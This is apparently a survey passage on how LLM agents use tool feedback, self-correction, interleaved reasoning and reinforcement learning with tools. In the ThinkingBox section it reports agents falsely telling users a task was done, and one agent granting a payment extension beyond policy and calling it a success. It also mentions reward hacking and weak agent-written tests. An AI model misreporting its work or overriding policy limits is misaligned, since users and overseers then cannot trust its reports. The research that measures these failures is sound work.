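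A prediction is useful here only if some possible result would contradict it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes work on small code models that treats a failing test as an executable counterexample. On this view, feedback is valuable because it refutes a particular program, which a second look at the problem would not do. The result also has to be specific enough to guide the revision. A failed test often doesn't show where the fault is, so FLARE, a method covered in the survey, adds a small diagnostic model to predict which lines are suspect.

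An agent that fails, reads an error message and tries again may succeed for reasons other than the feedback itself. It also gets a fresh attempt, more computation and a chance to fix its formatting, any of which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Comparing scores before and after feedback cannot separate these effects. The survey describes controlled experiments designed to do so, including one with a placebo.

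Agents often run code and then leave their patch unchanged. *To Run or Not to Run* found that commercial agents changed their code after running it in 49.2% of cases, with Claude Code at 67.5% and Codex at 31.0%. The paper suggests that most patches were either right the first time or wrong in a way that the feedback couldn't help with. Codex's low figure is not necessarily a fault, because an agent should leave a correct patch alone when the test passes.

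### Review without outside feedback

A model can also review an answer without using a tool, but it then has to check the answer with the same weights and context that produced it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the models of the time. Each model answered a question, then criticised its answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell by half after one round.

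The researchers then used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, and GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The stopping rule supplied a fact the model lacked, whether its current answer was correct. This kept the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, without any guidance on how to solve the problems. A survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

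Developers have since trained reasoning models that go back over their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems. The study used another model to find each answer in the chain of thought, then checked whether the text that followed changed it. In over 90% of cases, the later text only confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

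This shows that review after the first answer adds little on these problems. It does not show that reasoning models rarely correct themselves, because the count begins at the first complete answer and excludes corrections a model makes partway through a derivation. Kang and colleagues also trained models on chains of thought with either one or six candidate answers. Training on the longer chains raised final accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

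In results from 2026, the benefit of having models review their own answers depended heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks including SAT, a puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding suitable values is hard, but checking them only takes substitution. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Across five models, it made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on two broader reasoning tests. Gains on those tests were generally smaller, especially for the strongest models. The paper compared review with a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

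Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects of review in 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The overall change depends on how good the model was to begin with:

$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,r - A\,h$$

Here $A$ is the initial accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ is the share of right answers that it breaks. A model that starts at 95% and breaks 1% of its right answers has to repair more than 19% of its wrong ones to improve. A weak model can break a much larger share of its right answers and still improve. Llama-3.1-8B broke 44 of its 230 correct GSM8K answers but repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%.

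Some of these repairs may have little to do with noticing a mistake. Tianzhu Zhang checked the records for another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and found that about half of its first attempts on GSM8K had hit the token limit. In those cases, a second pass also gives the model more tokens to work on the problem.

The SAT results fit the distinction between information and computation. The prompt contains the formula, which is all the information needed to check an answer, so a model can find an error in its work by correctly doing a calculation that it skipped or got wrong. Review is much less likely to help when the model has misremembered a date or cannot see the file it needs to check its answer.

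### Results that agents ignore or misread

A tool result helps only if the model uses it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text listed a command that returned the full solution. The text appeared in 97.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, and the model used the command in 0.5%. On command-line tasks, three models came across a solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

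On the command-line tasks, GPT-OSS-120B used the file more often when it wrote more reasoning. Among runs in which it had seen the file, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. In AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every effort level. Engländer and colleagues attribute the failure to use the file to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information. Another possible explanation is that a model avoids a file labelled as the solution because copying it would be cheating. If so, agents may overlook ordinary evidence less often than they ignored these files.

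That explanation doesn't apply to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which studied embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated space). The experimenters probed an agent's belief about a fact before it acted, after it acted, and after it received feedback. Agents tended to form a strong but wrong belief as soon as they acted. The feedback shifted this belief slightly towards the truth but didn't overturn it, and the agents based their next step on the old belief. The study calls this belief inertia.

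Believing every tool result is also risky. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received accurate tool results, misleading results or no tool evidence, with the rest of the loop unchanged. Accurate results helped, but persistently misleading ones could leave an agent worse off than it would have been with no tool evidence.

Suppose the test in the earlier calculation, which divides the four causes in half, points to the wrong half 10% of the time. An agent that allows for this error rate still removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average. If the test always pointed to the wrong half, an agent that knew this would learn as much as it would from a perfect test, but one that took the result at face value would rule out the true cause and spend the rest of the run choosing between two wrong ones.

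### Weak tests

A test can be accurate and still miss a fault. Suppose the agent in the repair example writes its own test with the prices "4.50" and "3.50" and expects 4.00. A repair that converts every entry to a number passes this test, then crashes on the real data when it reaches "n/a". The test gave no information about that fault because the function would have passed with or without it.

*To Run or Not to Run* found that, in real repairs, patches that passed the agent's own checks often failed the official tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), a method for training coding agents, cites audits in which even a project's own tests accepted patches that behaved incorrectly. It also warns that tests written by agents may run the code and show its output without firmly asserting what the output should be. It therefore generates the tests separately and freezes them, so the agent can change the program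 but not the tests. A separate evaluator still makes the final judgement.

### Reports of success: ThinkingBox

Agents also report success when the records show otherwise. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the agent had succeeded.

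ThinkingBox is a sandbox built to catch this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and two kinds of internal staff support. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. The agent receives a policy to follow and a set of tools, and talks to a simulated user who reveals some details only when asked. The agent may take any route to the required result, but software compares the final records with that result and fails the attempt if anything is wrong, missing or extra.

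| Model | Attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved only 68 of them every time. Claude Opus 5 solved fewer tasks at least once but was far more consistent.

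Li and colleagues also gave eight of the models HumanEval+, a coding test in which the prompt describes a short Python function and the model writes it. Without an interpreter, all eight scored between 90.7% and 95.2%. Their ThinkingBox scores ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. When given an interpreter for HumanEval+, five models used it on every attempt, and their scores changed by less than a point. Their scores had little room to improve, and an interpreter adds few facts when the prompt already describes the task. In ThinkingBox, the agent has to find most of the facts in the records.

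A clean ending is weak evidence that an agent succeeded. In an analysis of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 84.9% ended cleanly, with a final message from the agent and no open question. In 67.2%, the agent had also made a call meant to change a record, and the last tool result contained no explicit error. These figures do not measure false claims of success, since an agent can end cleanly by telling the user that it could not help.

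One failed attempt does contain a false claim. An employee with read-only access to an internal application asks for permission to make changes. The agent looks up the employee's current access and tries to grant the new level, but the tool returns an error because the employee already has access. The agent needed to remove the old permission first, but instead it tells the employee that it has updated the access.

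In another case, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay. The agent looks up the account and finds two extensions in the past year, the most the policy allows. It copies the number into a support ticket, then grants a third extension and reports this as a success. The tools all worked and their results were accurate, but the agent did not compare the number of extensions with the limit.

Li and colleagues attribute an average of 79.9% of failures to tool use, which includes errors and unsuccessful lookups that the agent did not recover from. This probably overstates how many failures tool use caused, because they check for tool problems first and give each failure only one label. An attempt with both an unrecovered lookup and a wrong update therefore counts only as a tool problem. The benchmark also checks only the records on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that does the work correctly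 but then misdescribes it still passes.

Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the state of the world with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. An agent can do part of this comparison itself with one more epistemic action. In the access case, the agent looked up the employee's permissions near the start. Repeating that call at the end would have returned "read-only" again.

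## Reasoning between tool calls, and what is lost when it is deleted

After a tool returns a result, a model can write about that result before it makes the next call. The harness and the model's provider determine whether this text stays in later prompts. Keeping it makes every later prompt longer, so some systems delete it and leave only the calls and results.

### Three arrangements

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) compares three ways to arrange an agent's reasoning. With front-loaded reasoning, the model writes all its reasoning before its first tool call. With stateless reasoning, it reasons at each turn, but the software deletes its reasoning from earlier turns. With persistent interleaved reasoning, it reasons at each turn and can still read all its earlier reasoning. The AI company MiniMax built its M2 models to work with persistent reasoning.

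Let $H_t$ be the history that the model sees at turn $t$, and let $\oplus$ mean adding text to the end. If the software keeps the reasoning, the history grows like this:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus [r_t, a_t] \oplus [o_t]$$

If the software deletes it, the calls and observations remain but $r_t$ is gone:

$$H^{\text{drop}}_{t+1} = H^{\text{drop}}_t \oplus [a_t] \oplus [o_t]$$

After two rounds on a problem $q$, the model's context is $q\,r_1 a_1 o_1 r_2 a_2 o_2$ if the reasoning is kept and $q\,a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2$ if it is deleted.

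An agent that front-loads its reasoning can still adapt to what its tools return, because the model reads each observation and can use it to change the next call through its activations alone, without writing anything. It only loses the chance to work through the result in text, so MiniMax's argument that front-loading prevents adaptation is too strong.

### What the repair agent would have to work out again

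In the example of the failing `average` function, a model with front-loaded reasoning would have written only its first guess, that the list was empty. When the test returned a type error, the model would have had to abandon that guess and choose its next call without writing any more reasoning.

If the harness deleted earlier reasoning instead, the model would start round 3 with only the function, two calls and two observations. It would lose its notes that an empty list was the most likely cause and that the prices arrive as text. Neither loss matters much, because the error message rules out the first idea and confirms the second.

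During round 3, the model also works out that skipping "n/a" gives the average the test expects. If its edit had a typo and the test still failed, the model would see the edit in round 4 but not the reason for it. It would have to redo the arithmetic to tell whether the plan was wrong or the edit just had a typo.

On a long task, an agent might read thirty files and decide that most of them have nothing to do with the bug it is fixing. If its reasoning is then deleted, the remaining tool calls show which files it read but not what it concluded about them, so it has to reach those conclusions again or carry on without them.

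Written reasoning only works out what the context already implies, so if it is deleted but the observations remain, the agent has to redo the work but loses no facts. It can still lose choices that could have gone either way. If the model decided to repair the function first and clean up the data file afterwards, its calls so far would record only the first half of that plan. Reading them again, it might make a different plan or stop as soon as the test passed.

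### How far scores fall

MiniMax (2025) published figures for M2 in *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability*, a post urging developers to stop deleting the model's reasoning. The last column of the table gives the drop in score when reasoning is deleted, as a share of the score when it is kept.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
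| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 3% |
| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 26% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 29% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 10% |
| xBench (search) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 8% |

The post gives no error ranges, but a 23-point difference is unlikely to be noise. The small loss on SWE-bench Verified seems inconsistent with the company's 2026 report, which lists software engineering among the tasks that benefited most but gives no figures.

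Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports a larger loss in *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models*. Removing GPT-5-Codex's reasoning lowered its performance on Cursor's internal tests by 30%. The post says OpenAI saw a 3% drop for GPT-5 on SWE-bench.

Cursor concludes that the Codex model depends especially heavily on its earlier reasoning. That may be true, but Cursor's figure and OpenAI's come from different models and different tests. M2's losses ranged from 3% to 29% depending on the test, so the choice of test could explain the whole difference between the two figures. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 and M2 lost about the same share.

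### Why coding agents can lose so little

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested how well two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, perform when parts of their history are deleted. Both agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In some runs the researchers deleted material before the model's next turn, and in others they waited until it was two turns old. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved when all material of a given kind was deleted.

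| Deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, after two turns | Mini-SWE-agent, at once | Trae agent, after two turns | Trae agent, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Tool output | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Reasoning, calls and output | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Deleting all the reasoning did not clearly change how many tasks the agents solved. But deleting it immediately made Mini-SWE-agent's median run 105% longer and Trae agent's 35% longer. Both agents repeated much of their work, rereading material they had already seen at nearly twice the usual rate, and the model wrote up to five times as much reasoning per turn.

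In the delayed runs, deleting the whole history did far more damage than deleting only the reasoning or only the tool output. Reasoning and tool output can partly replace each other, because a model can reread a file to recover a conclusion, and its reasoning often repeats the part of a file that mattered.

SWE-bench may also understate how much an agent needs its history. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks without seeing tool output. The repositories and their fixes are public, so the model may have remembered some of the answers.

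### Different tasks and run lengths

Agents do not always make up for deleted reasoning. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from the same point in a run, with their earlier reasoning either kept or deleted. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, deleting the reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points in all four models tested. The runs without the earlier reasoning also tended to cost less, so the agents do not seem to have done extra work to replace it.

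On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, deleting the reasoning did not clearly reduce the number of tasks the four Qwen3 models solved, but for three of them the runs cost 1.7 to 1.9 times as much. Part of the increase came from reprocessing the edited history, but Qwen3-8B also wrote more after the deletion. gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks with its reasoning deleted and only 3 with it kept. The researchers had built a custom conversation format for that model, which may have caused the unusual result.

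Run length also matters. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) directly compared reasoning afresh, with earlier reasoning deleted, to keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. The agent had to archive log files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed but didn't give its new state, so the agent had to work out the current state from the whole history.

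In eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in about 2% of its attempts when its earlier reasoning was deleted, and keeping that reasoning lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping the reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. A model can reconstruct a short history fairly reliably by reasoning again, but mistakes are more likely when the history is longer.

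### The same deletion in different models

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, ran eight models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use. In each task, a user makes two to eight requests in a row. The researchers deleted the model's reasoning from earlier requests but kept its reasoning since the latest one, which is a milder deletion than MiniMax's.

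| Model | Reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Three of these models have 32 billion parameters, but their results range from no change to near-total failure, so size does not predict how much a model will be affected. The two GLM models also had very different results, even though they come from the same family.

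On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded whether its reasoning was kept or deleted, but it needed 6 calls with the reasoning and 410 without it. On another task, Baichuan made one call and stopped. R1-Distill listed the same directory 418 times in a run where the researchers deleted only the early reasoning.

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier reasoning mainly keeps a model on track and matters less as a store of results. Their evidence is that Qwen3-32B scored about the same whether they deleted a quarter, half or all of its history. But the deletions hardly affected that model, so its scores cannot show how the reasoning helped Baichuan. Baichuan's drop from 52% to almost zero could also have happened because the edited history looked unlike anything in its training.

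Differences of a few points are harder to interpret because they seem to depend on the details of the setup. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on the same leaderboard's multi-turn tasks and found that keeping the reasoning improved results by 2 to 5%. Li and colleagues found that keeping it lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 3 points. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average score on three of four conversational tasks, such as persuading someone to donate.

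### Why anyone deletes reasoning

Deleting reasoning can cost more than keeping it, even though the usual reason for deleting it is to save money. Providers store their computation for the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. If the harness removes a passage from the middle, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues allowed for this discount, delayed deletion was not cheaper than leaving the history alone in any of their 42 tests.

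Whether deleting the reasoning lowers the cost depends on the provider's software. Wisznia and colleagues priced the same Qwen3-8B runs under different rules. When the server could reuse its work on text the model had written, deleting the reasoning was 1.74 times as expensive as keeping it. When the server reused nothing, deleting it was 0.34 times as expensive.

### The Claude Code incident

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

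| Change | Dates | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence in internal tests |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices; no score given |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the stored computation had usually expired, so Anthropic would have to process the whole prompt again anyway. It planned to clear old reasoning once at that point and then go back to keeping it. Instead, the software cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and left only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost its reasoning from the current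 turn too. The history still contained the calls and edits, but not the reasons for them. The repeated deletions also made the stored computation useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The deletion overlapped with the lower effort setting until 7 April, so complaints from those weeks could reflect either change. Only the bug remained for the next three days, but Anthropic gives no measurements for that period. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions these were. The incident is good evidence that deletion can cause visible problems in real use, but it can't be used to estimate their size.

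The later instruction told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found the 3% drop, in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, by removing lines of the prompt and rerunning its tests. Either word limit could have caused the drop. It also isn't clear how much the instruction reduced Claude's reasoning, because the model may have kept writing at length in its thinking section. Weeks of earlier testing had shown no loss, and the drop appeared only after Anthropic widened the set of evaluations. Because the result was picked out this way, it probably overstates the average effect.

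### Does an agent need its old reasoning?

MiniMax trained M2 on runs that mix reasoning with tool calls and results, and designed it to read its earlier reasoning. Deleting that reasoning leaves M2 with a kind of history that was rare in its training. The same is probably true of GPT-5-Codex, because OpenAI's interface is also designed to pass reasoning from turn to turn. If either model performs worse after the deletion, that shows that it relies on its earlier reasoning, but an agent trained without access to old reasoning might have learned to record the information it needs elsewhere.

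The Qwen3 results partly support this explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi note that Qwen3's standard chat format removes earlier reasoning by default. If Qwen3 was trained with the same format, that would explain why Li and colleagues found so little change when they removed earlier reasoning. But Qwen3-8B was among the models that lost correct answers on HotpotQA, where reasoning was deleted while the agent was still working on a single question, so any such training did not prevent the loss there.

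A fair test would train two copies of one model, one with its earlier reasoning kept and one with it deleted, and then run each copy the way it was trained. None of these studies did this, but Wisznia and colleagues mention several methods that train models to work with less of their old reasoning. One of them, SWE-AGILE, keeps recent reasoning in full and shortens older reasoning to digests.

### Could a plan in a file do the same job?

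Deleting a block of reasoning also deletes any notes in it, such as a plan, a list of failed attempts or a fact copied from a long file. A drop in performance could come from losing these notes, and the model might do just as well if it kept them elsewhere. For example, it could write its plan to a file. The call that creates the file would stay in the history, and the model could reread the file later.

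*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. They continued saved runs with different parts of the reasoning removed. The score was 0.872 both with all the reasoning and with only the latest reasoning kept. Removing only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and removing all of it lowered the score to 0.675. In another run, they cleared the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk, and the score stayed at 0.759. The agent no longer needed the reasoning once its conclusions were in the code.

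They also looked for points in agents' runs where an intermediate conclusion or plan existed only in the reasoning. At 67% of these points, the agent later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or changed its plan. It did so at 36% of points where the same kind of content was already in a file, code or tool output. Some of this gap may be due to how far along the task was, since agents tend to write things to files later in a run.

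The same study also found that deleting all earlier reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score on 80 workplace tasks from 62.7 to 71.8, with the largest gain on security tasks. This result is harder to explain. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the security score by 20 points. Such a small deletion probably didn't remove much harmful content, and the original security score may have been unusually low.

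A plan stored in a file can go out of date, as can notes in the history. Mouseli and Moayedi locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, keeping its notes raised the number of attempts to move the locked file from 10 to 31 out of 75. When it reasoned again before acting, the notes made it more responsive to the change. A plan in a file would probably work in much the same way, helping an agent that checks it against the latest results.

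No one has yet directly tested whether a plan file can replace deleted reasoning. Li and colleagues recommend writing a summary before deleting a model's reasoning but did not measure the effect. The plan is also hard to isolate in such an experiment because, as *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) points out, reasoning models restate parts of it while they work on later steps. Removing only the original plan leaves these copies in place, while removing every block of reasoning also deletes much that is not part of the plan. The paper suggests replacing the reasoning with other text of the same length, or cutting only the passages that state the plan.

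### How current interfaces pass reasoning along

Developers who use commercial models usually cannot read the full reasoning, but their software may still have to send it back. OpenAI's Responses API represents reasoning as separate items, sometimes encrypted, which the harness includes in the next request. Cursor considers this important enough to have set up alerts for missing items. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface had no way to send reasoning back, and MiniMax blamed this for much of the accidental deletion it saw in late 2025.

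Anthropic returns thinking blocks, which the harness adds to the history with the rest of the response. Developers can use a setting to clear older blocks and choose how many to keep. Claude Code misused this setting. Li and colleagues say that, by default, Anthropic's servers remove reasoning from earlier user turns but require it during the current series of tool calls. Claude Code normally keeps reasoning from earlier turns too. Wisznia and colleagues warn that providers' rules change from one model version to the next.

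According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a developer can let Google's servers store the conversation and handle the reasoning automatically. A developer who manages the history instead must return every thought block exactly as it arrived. Each block contains an encrypted signature that represents the model's reasoning, and some also contain a readable summary. These instructions apply even if the developer switches to another Gemini model partway through, because Google's servers handle compatibility.

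Switching to another company's model can remove the agent's earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's encrypted reasoning as tied to the service that issued it, and say that services which forward requests between companies commonly remove all earlier reasoning. The new model then has to continue from the tool calls and results alone.

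## How models are trained to reason with tools

Ordinary training text contains few examples of an agent at work, because people write up their conclusions and seldom record every command they ran. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an open model built for agents, describes multi-step tool use as rare in natural data and costly to produce. Developers therefore train models to use tools separately, usually in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example trajectories. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own runs when they end in a correct or verified result.

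### Imitating example trajectories

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to make each step of an example more probable given everything before it. The examples usually come from a stronger model. To train M2, MiniMax generated many attempts at each task and kept only those that passed a check suited to the subject. For web research, it kept an attempt only if the pages the agent had retrieved supported the answer, so that M2 would not learn to present remembered answers as findings. M2 learned its interleaved reasoning by copying these examples.

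Feng, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) made the training examples for *ReTool* from written solutions to mathematics problems, replacing the hand calculations with code and the interpreter's output. They threw out any rewritten solution whose final answer was wrong. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME. After training to imitate these examples, it scored 40.9% with the interpreter, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 67.0%.

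*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) argues that imitation generalises poorly to unfamiliar or complex tool use. One likely reason is that the model is trained on another agent's runs, which show what a good agent does after a good first step but not what to do after the mistakes the model itself tends to make.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the runs. MiniMax describes the setting as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next situation depends only on the current one and on what happens there. The state $s_t$ is everything in the model's context at step $t$. The action $a_t$ is everything the model writes before it stops, so it covers both the reasoning and the tool call, which the notation for a run kept apart. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and a transition function produces the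 next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

In the first round of the repair example, the state was the user's request and the failing function. The action was the guess about an empty list together with the command to run the test, and the observation was the type error. The transition added the action and the observation to the context.

MiniMax counts the harness as part of the environment, so the transition function $f$ can include deleting old reasoning or replacing the history with a summary, as well as adding text. Each state-action pair is a separate training sample, so a model can train on the same kind of shortened histories it will receive in use.

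A reward then scores the run, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can differentiate through a search engine or a test suite to find out how the weights should change. Policy-gradient methods get around this by making the model's own choices more probable in runs that went well and less probable in runs that went badly:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k m_k\, A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid q, y_{<k})\right]$$

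Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the trajectory for problem $q$. The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better the run went than expected. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens a tool returned.

The advantage is commonly set by having the model attempt the same problem several times, then subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token the model wrote in a correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token it wrote in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The Kimi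 team therefore picked problems of moderate difficulty for this stage.

### Why observations stay out of the loss

The mask removes the tool's tokens from the loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The model still reads those tokens, but it is not trained to make them more or less probable.

This follows from how a trajectory comes about. Its log-probability is a sum of two parts, one for what the model wrote and one for what the environment returned:

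$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log E(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The second part does not depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. Without a mask, training would treat the observations as the model's own choices. It would push the model towards writing the search result itself after a successful run, and would make an accurate search result less probable after a failed one, even if the model's only mistake was in how it used the result. *ToRL* gives a similar reason for masking: to stop the model from memorising particular outputs.

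To measure the effect of the mask, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine, once with the mask and once without. The masked version averaged 43.1% across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% for the unmasked version, and did better on every set. The gap may be a different size in other setups, because these runs are sensitive to details. Switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm while keeping the mask lowered the average to 35.0%.

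Even with masking, the model has to continue from tool output that it would not have written itself. According to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, this makes the model more likely to produce tokens to which it assigns very low probability, which destabilises training. In the paper's experiments, training collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of runs, but became stable when they made only one, so that the runs always came from the current model.

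### Which step deserves the credit

In the example with eight attempts, every token in a correct run got the same advantage, 1.73, whether it belonged to the call that found the bug or to a call that listed the same directory for the fourth time. Over enough runs, the credit given to useless calls averages out, because they appear in failed runs as well as successful ones. But the number of runs needed grows with their length, and MiniMax's runs can reach 192,000 tokens with thousands of actions.

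MiniMax therefore adds two other rewards to the one for the task itself:

$$R_t = \alpha R_t^{\text{process}} + \beta R_t^{\text{speed}} + R_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The process reward applies during the run, penalising badly formatted tool calls and mixed languages and favouring well-structured reasoning between steps. The speed reward compares the run's duration with a reference time, which encourages the model to make independent calls in parallel. The performance reward is for doing the task. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the process and speed rewards count.

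Each step gets credit only for rewards that arrive at that step or later, minus a baseline. The penalty for a badly formatted call in the fiftieth round therefore lowers the credit for that call and for the steps before it, but not for the steps after it. This sharpens the signal somewhat, but it can't show which step solved the task, because the main reward usually arrives at the end and is credited to every step. The process reward does distinguish between steps, but mostly by their form, so it wouldn't penalize a pointless call that was neatly formatted. The speed reward discourages pointless calls because they take time, though it would also discourage a slow test that was worth running.

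Rewarding individual steps can also distort what the model learns. *ToRL* tested subtracting half a point for code that failed to run, but this did not improve performance. The paper suggests that the penalty may encourage very simple programs that rarely fail but also rarely solve anything. Feng and colleagues left out such a penalty to avoid reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers intended.

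Qian and colleagues, by contrast, argue that checking only the final answer is too coarse, but their tasks are different. A mathematics problem with one Python interpreter has many good routes to a single answer. When a task offers several tools, each with its own arguments, a model can choose the right tool but get one argument wrong, and a reward based only on the final answer treats this as a complete failure.

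### What models learned without being shown

Three experiments from spring 2025 tested how much of this a model could learn when rewarded for its final answer but not for using its tool.

| Trained model | Tool | Imitation stage | Test | With the tool | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | Python | None | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | About 29% |
| ReTool-32B | Python | Solutions rewritten with code | AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 40.0% |
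| Search-R1-7B | Search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | None | Seven sets of questions | 43.1% | 27.6% |

All three gained a great deal from the tool. The ToRL result is the least certain, because the AIME has only 30 problems and the model answered each once, so the gap is about four problems. Feng and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Their model also needed only 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the version without code.

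Training with search did not always help smaller models. In Jin and colleagues' study, the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with search scored 8.8% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. The same model trained without search scored 22.4%.

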